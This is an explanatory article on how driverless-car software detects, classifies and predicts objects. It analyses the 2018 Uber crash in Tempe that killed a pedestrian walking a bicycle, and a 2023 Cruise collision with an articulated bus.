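# Collisions of driverless vehicles with animals, debris and atypical road users

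## How a driverless car detects, classifies and predicts what is on the road

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which an automated driving system does all the driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a legal order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines such a system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within set conditions such as certain streets or weather. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it throughout. During development, a company often seats a test operator in the vehicle to take over if the system fails, and the vehicle still counts as automated under the order. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its vehicles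 have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

Driverless cars mostly meet ordinary traffic, but they have also hit animals, debris, a pickup truck under tow and a woman walking a bicycle. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) sorted 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Light vehicles account for 1,437 of them. In 144 of those, the vehicle drove forward into something other than moving traffic: 111 stationary or other objects, 21 pedestrians or animals, and 12 parked vehicles. The count combines pedestrians and animals, so it doesn't show how many were animals. The automated driving system was not engaged at impact in 17 of the 144 crashes.

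According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), a federal crash report gives the company, the vehicle, the month, any alleged injuries, and whether automation was active in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company also writes a narrative, parts of which it may ask the agency to withhold. Filing a report does not establish fault. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to file whether or not it has verified or agrees with the information, and in 97% of the rear-end crashes that Wiacek counted, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

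### What the sensors measure

Cameras record the colour and brightness of light from each direction. Only cameras can read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Since the light travels to the object and back, the range is the speed of light multiplied by half the delay. A pulse reflected by a pedestrian 60 metres away returns after 0.4 millionths of a second. Many thousands of these returns make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings that does not depend on daylight.

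Radar works in a similar way but uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and dust far better than light does but give coarser outlines. It is particularly good at measuring speed, because the frequency of the echo shifts with the motion of the object that reflected it. But the shift shows only motion towards or away from the sensor. A person crossing the road at a right angle to the car adds almost nothing to this shift by walking, so the software has to work out their sideways speed by comparing their positions over time.

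Sensor hardware has improved a good deal since 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test car that Uber operated that year, which had one roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars and ten cameras. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with coverage up to 500 metres. Short-range lidars add distances to the camera images close to the car, where centimetres matter around pedestrians and opening car doors (Waymo, 2026). Occlusion remains a problem, because no camera or lidar can measure the far side of a parked van or what stands behind it.

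### One pedestrian, from detection to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a crosswalk 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 mph (8.9 metres per second).

A driverless car first has to detect that an object is there. The lidar returns a cluster of points about as tall as a person, the camera image contains a patch that differs from the road around it, and the radar may register an echo. The software separates these signals from the background and groups them as one object. Developers call this combination sensor fusion, and Waymo (2021) describes it as a way to raise confidence in each detection.

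Tracking then links the cluster in one scan to the same object's cluster in the next, and stores the positions as the object's tracking history. If the cluster has moved 0.7 metres away from the kerb in half a second, the object is travelling straight across the road at 1.4 metres per second. Classification assigns the object to a category, here "pedestrian", based on its shape, appearance and movement.

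The design that the NTSB describes predicts an object's path by assigning it a goal that suits its category, then generating several possible trajectories from that goal and the object's tracking history. For example, a car may be 4.5 seconds from a crosswalk where a pedestrian who keeps walking will by then be 6.3 metres from the kerb. If the car's lane runs from 3 to 6.5 metres from the kerb, the two paths meet. But the pedestrian may hesitate or turn back, and the category alone does not determine which trajectory is most likely. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, points out that traditional perception software recognises pedestrians well but not their expressions and gestures, although people at a crosswalk often look towards a driver to signal that they mean to cross.

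The motion planner uses the prediction to set the car's steering and speed. Stopping five metres short of the crosswalk takes a deceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. The software continually repeats all these steps and revises the plan with each new position.

An early error affects the later steps. Suppose the software loses the pedestrian's tracking history when the pedestrian is one metre from the kerb, and so treats them as stationary. It then predicts that the pedestrian will stay two metres outside the lane and not cross the car's path, so the car holds its speed, even though the sensors have measured the pedestrian's position correctly.

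### Fixed categories and unknown objects

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled with categories the developers fixed in advance. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, call this the closed-set assumption. The model they use was trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street images with 19 categories, including car, person and traffic light but no animals. Such models often misclassify or overlook objects outside their categories.

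A typical classifier computes a score s for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability of category i is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^s over all the categories on the list. These probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". If a classifier with three categories scores a deer 2 for bicycle, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for vehicle, the output is 67% bicycle, 24% pedestrian and 9% vehicle. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so information about how poorly the deer fits every category is lost.

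Developers can add a rule that treats an object as unknown if its highest class probability is below, say, 70%. A low maximum is a useful warning sign, and Yan and Elger describe a family of detection methods that build on it. But the classifier may give a deer a 95% probability of being a bicycle, and the rule would miss it. It may also give a real cyclist at an odd angle only 60%, and the rule would then treat the cyclist as unknown. More labelled examples cannot entirely solve the problem either. Aurora (2021), a developer of driverless trucks, considers it virtually impossible to train a system on every object it could meet on a road, and gives the example of trailers stacked with antique furniture.

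The software relies on an object's label to predict how it will move. A vehicle in a lane will probably continue along it, and a bicycle will probably move with the traffic, but a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. If the label is wrong, the software therefore uses the wrong set of likely movements. It has no such set for an unknown object, and Uber's 2018 software, for example, treated unknown objects as stationary.

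### Detecting occupied space without naming the object

Software can also detect obstacles without classifying them. A lidar pulse that returns from 30 metres away shows that something reflective is there and that the line up to it is clear, but gives no information about the space beyond. By combining many pulses, the software can divide the surroundings into free, occupied and hidden space. *What a Perception System Doesn’t See*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, presents work along these lines by Peiyun Hu, then a doctoral student at the university. Hu objected that perception software usually tried to match lidar points to a library of known object shapes and ignored the areas that the lidar could not reach.

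Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes two layers of software. One identifies and tracks known categories such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The other, the "Remainder Explainer", examines sensor returns that match no known category and determines whether they come from a physical obstacle. It also computes an avoidance score from the object's size, probable material and motion, because a truck should not swerve for a plastic bag but must avoid a cinder block. A tumbleweed scores as soft enough to run over if the truck cannot change lanes. Near El Paso, the layer detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, and the truck steered around it, although the layer's training data contained no such object. Aurora chose this example and does not publish how many obstacles the layer has missed.

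Knowing that an object occupies a space is little help in predicting what it will do next. Software can still track an object it cannot name and project its motion forward. In Aurora's example, a box falls from a pickup truck, and the system tags it as a generic moving object, estimates its future position and stops the vehicle. This should work well for a box, which obeys simple mechanics. The last half-second of movement is a weaker guide for a dog, which can reverse direction in a moment. There are also situations in which a vehicle should not proceed even though its lane is clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire beside a physically clear lane, where the right response is to turn around or take another route.

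### Missed hazards and false alarms

Any detector needs a threshold, a level of evidence above which the car responds. Engineers describe the detector's accuracy at that threshold with two ratios, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the software detects. In Aurora's example, software that finds eight of nine pedestrians has a recall of 89%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. If the software reports six parked cars and one is a dumpster, its precision is 83%.

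Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. For example, a fleet might pass 1,000 doubtful objects in a week, of which 10 are dangerous (bricks, ladders) and 990 harmless (bags, steam, exhaust). With a strict threshold, the cars might brake for 7 of the dangerous objects and 5 of the harmless ones, so recall is 70% and precision 58%. With a looser threshold, they might brake for 9 of the dangerous objects and 99 of the harmless ones, so recall rises to 90% and precision drops to 8%. The fleet avoids two more hazards but makes 94 more needless stops. Precision falls this far because harmless objects are so much more common than dangerous ones.

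False alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a cloud of exhaust may be hit from behind. The NTSB reports that Uber built a delay into its test car's emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Early detection reduces this problem, since a car that detects a possible obstacle 200 metres away can slow gently while its sensors gather more evidence, but at 20 metres it has no time to do so.

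### Stopping distance

How much time there is depends on speed. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second when the hazard comes into view, t is the time in seconds until the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The car covers vt before it begins to slow. It then takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which gives v²/2a.

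Suppose a car takes one second to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, a fairly hard stop on dry road and the limit for automatic braking in Uber's test car, according to the NTSB. At 20 mph (8.9 metres per second), the car travels 8.9 metres before braking and 5.7 metres while braking, just under 15 metres in all. At 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), it travels 20.1 metres before braking and 28.9 metres while braking, a total of 49. The braking distance is about five times as long at 2.25 times the speed.

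If an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead, the car at 20 mph stops with half the gap to spare, while the car at 45 mph hits it at more than 36 mph. The time the software takes to classify an obstacle or confirm that a hazard is real counts towards t, and each extra second at 45 mph uses up another 20 metres. By the same formula, braking cannot prevent some collisions. If a dog runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of a car at 20 mph, a driver who needs one second to respond reaches it before the brakes take hold. A computer that needs half a second still hits it at about 12 mph, unless there is room to steer around it.

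### What has changed since 2018

The chain above follows the design of 2018, in which separate pieces of software handled separate steps. As late as 2021, Waymo listed perception, behaviour prediction and planning as major parts, each with its own machine-learning models. A weakness of this design is that limited information passes between the parts. If perception passes on only a category, a position and a velocity, the software that predicts movement receives no information about a limp, a leash or a tow bar that appeared in the camera image.

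By December 2025 Waymo had described a single large model with three main components. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare or complicated scenes from camera images. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. The components are linked by embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can carry far more information than a label. The model learns what these numbers mean in training. Waymo trains all the components together and uses the large model to train smaller ones that run on board.

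The older steps remain in Waymo's system, whose outputs still include objects and predictions of other road users' movements, according to Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by the company's head of machine-learning infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the vision-language component to the systems that Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe, but calls Waymo's design a hybrid because it has a separate fast encoder. Waymo concedes that vision-language models react too slowly to control the car from moment to moment and, without help, estimate positions in space too poorly. The car must therefore rely on the path through the fast encoder to respond to an animal that bolts into the lane, however well the slower model might describe it.

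Waymo also runs an independent layer on the car that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can reject it. The company justifies this layer by arguing that decisions are hard to understand when a network goes straight from pixels to steering commands. Its model represents objects explicitly so that Waymo can check the car's plans during the drive, run large-scale simulations efficiently, and produce feedback for evaluation and training. Crash investigators can also use a log of the objects' positions, categories and predicted paths to locate the step that failed.

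## The pedestrian walking a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that was still in development. The system had been in control for 19 minutes, and one test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat.

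The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* traces the software's actions step by step. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a fuller account. Uber supplied the recordings for both. The car's speed and motion in those recordings agreed with data from Volvo's recorders, but the object categories and predicted paths come only from Uber's system.

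Northbound Mill Avenue has two through lanes here, and two left-turn lanes begin to form beside the median. The car was in the right through lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg came from the median, on the car's left. Brick paving there looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) further north. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb. Judging by the lane widths in the final report, she was then about 30 feet (9 metres) from the middle of the car's lane. She covered that distance in 5.6 seconds, an average of about 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walk.

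### What the software recorded

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip and tracked her until the impact. The table lists each change in her assigned category or predicted path, and each entry applied until the next.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
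|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left through lane |
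| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane; fully in its path |

The text of the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives "other", Uber's name for an unknown object, as the system's first classification of the pedestrian. The text of the final report and the tables in both reports give "vehicle" instead.

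For the first four seconds, the software predicted no collision, however it classified the pedestrian. A car in the right lane would not hit a vehicle that stayed in the left lane, or a stationary object there.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software predicted that she would stay where she was and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, into the gap the car would have used, and within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

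The category then changed back to bicycle, and for the first time the predicted path fully overlapped the car's own. This prediction was probably wrong too. The software normally predicted that a bicycle in a travel lane would ride along it with the traffic, and the table gives the car's lane as the bicycle's path. So the software detected the danger because Herzberg had already reached the lane, without ever having predicted that she would cross the road.

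The car slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds before impact because its planned route included a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg.

### Lost positions and missing goals

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history, but whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the history and treated the object as new. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg was standing still, although she had walked about two metres since the radar detected her. It made the same prediction at 2.6 seconds, by which time she had walked about five metres.

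The software treated unknown objects as stationary, assigned them no goal, and counted them as obstacles only if they lay directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a box that has fallen off a truck and come to rest. But the software kept changing the pedestrian's category, and each time it switched her to "unknown object", it discarded the record of her movement and stopped predicting that she might move.

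The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously detected them and classified them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report attributes the missing classification to her location. But the report also describes how the software handled pedestrians in the middle of a block, which would make little sense if it could not recognise them there. Elsewhere the NTSB attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects, and it does not establish what part the bicycle played.

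The timeline suggests that the lost tracking history, which most accounts of the crash emphasise, was only part of the reason the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, attributes the failure to the path information that disappeared at each reclassification. But from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the category stayed at "bicycle", and the software had an unbroken tracking history in which Herzberg moved more than a metre to the right. Throughout that second, it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed the motion that the lidar measured. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many more factors than the table shows. If it is right, keeping the tracking history through each reclassification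 might not have been enough while the software expected bicycles to follow their lanes.

Vasquez and other Uber operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the automated system was driving, though the final report elsewhere uses the word "occasionally". Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists jaywalkers and animals among the situations for which Uber trained its operators, and trainees encountered motorised pedestrian dummies on a closed course. The company had prepared its operators for jaywalkers but had not included jaywalking among the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. Jaywalkers are also an obvious risk to plan for, since over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, as NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted in a statement attached to the final report.

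### One second without braking

Once the software had recognised a danger, separate rules governed braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. A low limit on jerk makes the car brake gradually, which is comfortable for passengers but lengthens the stopping distance.

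In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During the delay the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, and the operator had a chance to take over. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the operator at the same time, but according to the NTSB it gave no alert when the delay began.

After the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, as it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The false alarms that the delay guarded against could also have triggered hard braking in these cases, and the company relied on the operator to handle them.

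Under the rules, an emergency was a situation that required harder braking than the limits allowed. After another second at almost full speed, the car would need to brake even harder, unless the object had moved away or a new path had opened up. Taken literally, the rules let the software brake hard after action suppression only if the hazard had already eased. If the hazard persisted, as it did in Tempe, the operator was responsible for stopping the car.

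The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing planned braking may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because together they removed protection that the car would otherwise have had.

In Tempe the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alarm sounded. A slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the gentle slowdown had begun when Vasquez turned the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

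### How much braking could have achieved

The stopping-distance formula given earlier assumes that the brakes reach full force as soon as they take hold. Uber's jerk limit ruled this out. At 5 metres per second cubed, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared. If v is the initial speed, j the jerk and t the time since braking began, then during the build-up

speed lost = jt²/2

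distance covered = vt − jt³/6

From 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), the car loses 4.9 metres per second in those 1.4 seconds and covers about 26 metres. Stopping from the remaining 15.2 metres per second under full braking takes another 15.2²/(2 × 7), or about 16.5 metres. The total is about 42 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. The car therefore had to start braking about that long before impact to stop short of Herzberg. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 metres away. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds, when the software instead predicted a bicycle travelling along the left lane, would have been just early enough.

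Immediate braking at 1.2 seconds would still have reduced the speed of impact. Under the higher jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed, which Uber adopted after the crash, a car braking from 43 mph would have reached its full deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds. It would have covered 6.6 metres in that time and slowed to 18.1 metres per second. Over the remaining 15.7 metres it would have slowed to √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7), which is about 10.4 metres per second, or 23 mph. An impact at that speed has roughly a third of the energy of one at 39 mph.

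With the original jerk limit, the same calculation gives an impact at about 35 mph, because the braking force would still have been building up when the car reached her. Ending action suppression alone would therefore have made little difference so close to the collision. The gradual onset of braking added more to the impact speed than the one-second delay did. These estimates use speeds recorded at only a few moments and do not account for any lag in the brakes.

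### The braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) shows that the public learned of the disabled automatic braking two months after the crash, from the NTSB's preliminary report. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for disabling Volvo's systems. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both companies' systems sent them.

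Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video from the car. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because it arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

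The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in a good result. According to its specification, the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling, so there was little margin. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provides better evidence. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the Uber car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

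The NTSB concluded that Volvo's production system, which Uber's had replaced, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It also found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's, even though it had a lidar and many more cameras and radars.

### The operator

With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking limited, the operator was the last safeguard. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and kept looking down for five seconds. By the time she looked up, action suppression had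 begun. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Accounts differ on which device Vasquez was looking at instead of the road. A television show played on her personal phone throughout the trip, according to records from her streaming account. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events to Uber, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, Newsday reported.

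The street was considerably brighter than it appears in footage from the car's forward-facing cameras. The footage shows Herzberg emerging from darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes it seem that no driver could have seen her in time. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle at several points along Herzberg's likely route while another officer drove the same car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test favoured the driver, who was moving slowly and knew where to look, but 637 feet leaves a wide margin to allow for that.

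The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure allows for the curve before the crash site, where even a careful driver might not have looked towards the median. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site. If anything, the estimate is cautious. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 metres per second squared) on that road, enough to stop it from 44 mph in about 21 metres. Uber's software, keeping within its limits, needed twice that distance from almost the same speed.

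Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB describes her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely the more reliably it works. Uber's system had worked reliably enough to encourage complacency. Between September 2016 and the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A car under automated control ran into something only once, when it struck a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane.

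Uber had also weakened its supervision of operators. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to note unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

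### Cause and liability

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB treated the software's failures as part of risk assessment rather than the probable cause, because it expects a system under development to fail and asks whether the company had prepared for that.

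The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. The courts dealt only with the operator. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

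Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who bears civil liability when an AI-based system contributes to a death. They argue that shortcomings in Uber's risk assessment and software shifted risk onto the operator. An earlier warning, for example, would have made up for some of the operator's inattention. The software contributed to the crash, but it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.

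Vasquez broke a rule she knew, and the argument does not excuse her. But we can learn little about the design from a conviction. If a different operator had looked up in time, the software would have made the same wrong predictions, and the public would probably never have heard of them.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed each of the rules that had failed in Tempe. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its category changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber first shortened action suppression and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of an impact, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

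After the crash, Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove. The companies had previously switched Volvo's system off because of two problems, which they solved within nine months. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies worked out which system would take priority if both triggered emergency braking.

Uber also went back to two operators per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

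Uber told the NTSB that the new braking rules had not increased false alarms. This claim has limited value because Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car at that speed stops in about 11 metres, so the software has far less road ahead to assess and can wait longer before braking hard. Uber had introduced action suppression because of a concern that arose on roads where its cars drove at up to 45 mph.

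Uber did not go on to run driverless cars itself. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

### Uber's re-run of the crash

The NTSB asked Uber how its changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran that night's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, then predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. According to Uber, the car would not have hit her.

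Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres from the crash site. From 45 mph, a steady deceleration of less than 3 metres per second squared would stop it within that distance, so the car had ample room to stop if the software did start to brake then. Recorded data is fairly well suited to testing whether the software would have done so, because the simulated car is in the same place as the real one until it brakes, and would have received the same sensor readings.

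It is much harder to judge whether the software would have recognised Herzberg under slightly different conditions. Uber's engineers had six months to work on the software after the crash, and by then they knew where she had walked and how the old version had misclassified her. Even if they did not tune the new version to this scene, developers naturally keep working until a known failure disappears, so success on that case is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next person who pushes something unusual across a road. Volvo varied Herzberg's speed and angle, but Uber's run, as the NTSB describes it, used only her known positions.

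The re-run also combined all the changes with others that the NTSB does not list, so it cannot show whether the preserved tracking history, the new goal for pedestrians or a better classifier made the difference. A replay of a single crash also does not measure false alarms, so software that brakes for every doubtful object within 90 metres would have passed this test too.

The NTSB reported Uber's results without describing any attempt to repeat them independently. It concluded from these results and the Volvo, Thatcham and other tests only that some of the changes could have directly affected the outcome, which seems about right. The re-run is good evidence that Uber had corrected the specific errors in the timeline, but weak evidence that the new software was safe. Stronger evidence would require outsiders to run the software on the original recordings, many variations of them, and enough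 ordinary driving to count the needless stops.

No regulator could demand this. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate the assessments. In its reply, NHTSA (2020) declined to make them compulsory, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective.

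## An articulated bus, a towed pickup and a delivery robot, 2023 to 2024

Uber's software in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, but a car can also hit something that its software has identified correctly. Between March 2023 and December 2024, a Cruise car rear-ended an articulated bus, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup while a truck was towing it, and another Waymo car hit a delivery robot. Neither company blamed any of these collisions on how its software had classified the object.

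Besides a category label for each object, the software needs a motion model, a set of assumptions it uses to calculate where the object will be in the next few seconds. It typically assumes that a car travels in the direction it points and that a trailer follows the vehicle towing it. The label usually determines the motion model, but the model can be wrong even when the label is right, in which case better classification does not fix the error.

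In an early example, on 14 February 2016, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (2016) reports that the car was trying to get around some sandbags in a wide lane. According to Google, both the car and its test driver predicted that the bus would slow down or let the car continue. Three seconds later the car moved back towards the centre of the lane and struck the side of the bus. The car and its test driver had both identified the bus correctly but wrongly predicted what the bus driver would do.

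### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint that let it bend around corners. No one was injured. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, but Claims Journal (2023) described it as moderate.

Cruise reported the fault on a federal form for safety defects, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The report lists three conditions that had to occur in sequence. The software first detected both sections of the bus, then the bus moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close to the car. The bus was pulling out from a stop into the car's lane, which is ordinary behaviour for a city bus and which Cruise called reasonable and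 predictable.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains the error. The software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front, as the rear of an articulated bus does. But the sensors could no longer detect the front section, and the software treated it as still moving forward. It therefore predicted that the rear section would keep moving too, even though the rear was directly ahead of the car and slowing down.

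The error in such a prediction grows quickly. If a bus slows at a steady rate a and the software expects it to hold its speed, the predicted position is wrong by at²/2 after t seconds. Suppose the bus and the car are both travelling at 20 mph, 10 metres apart, and the bus starts to slow at 2 metres per second squared. The prediction is off by 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. If the car starts to brake at 7 metres per second squared after 2.5 seconds, it stays just over a metre clear of the bus. If it starts half a second later, it hits the bus while moving about 11 mph faster than the bus. Cruise did not publish the actual speeds and distances, but the example illustrates how a short delay could cause a collision like this one.

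Because the bus's two sections are attached, a rear section 4 metres short of its predicted position means that the front section cannot be where the software places it either. The software should have used the measured position of the rear to correct its estimate for the hidden front, but it used that estimate to predict the position of the rear.

Simpler software that treated the visible rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have braked earlier. The more precise label made the prediction worse because the motion model used with it needed information that the sensors had stopped supplying.

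Software should still keep track of objects it cannot see, such as a cyclist who passes behind a parked van. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history at each reclassification, which was worse. But the longer the cyclist stays hidden, the less certain the estimated position becomes, and the software should give it less weight than anything the sensors can currently measure.

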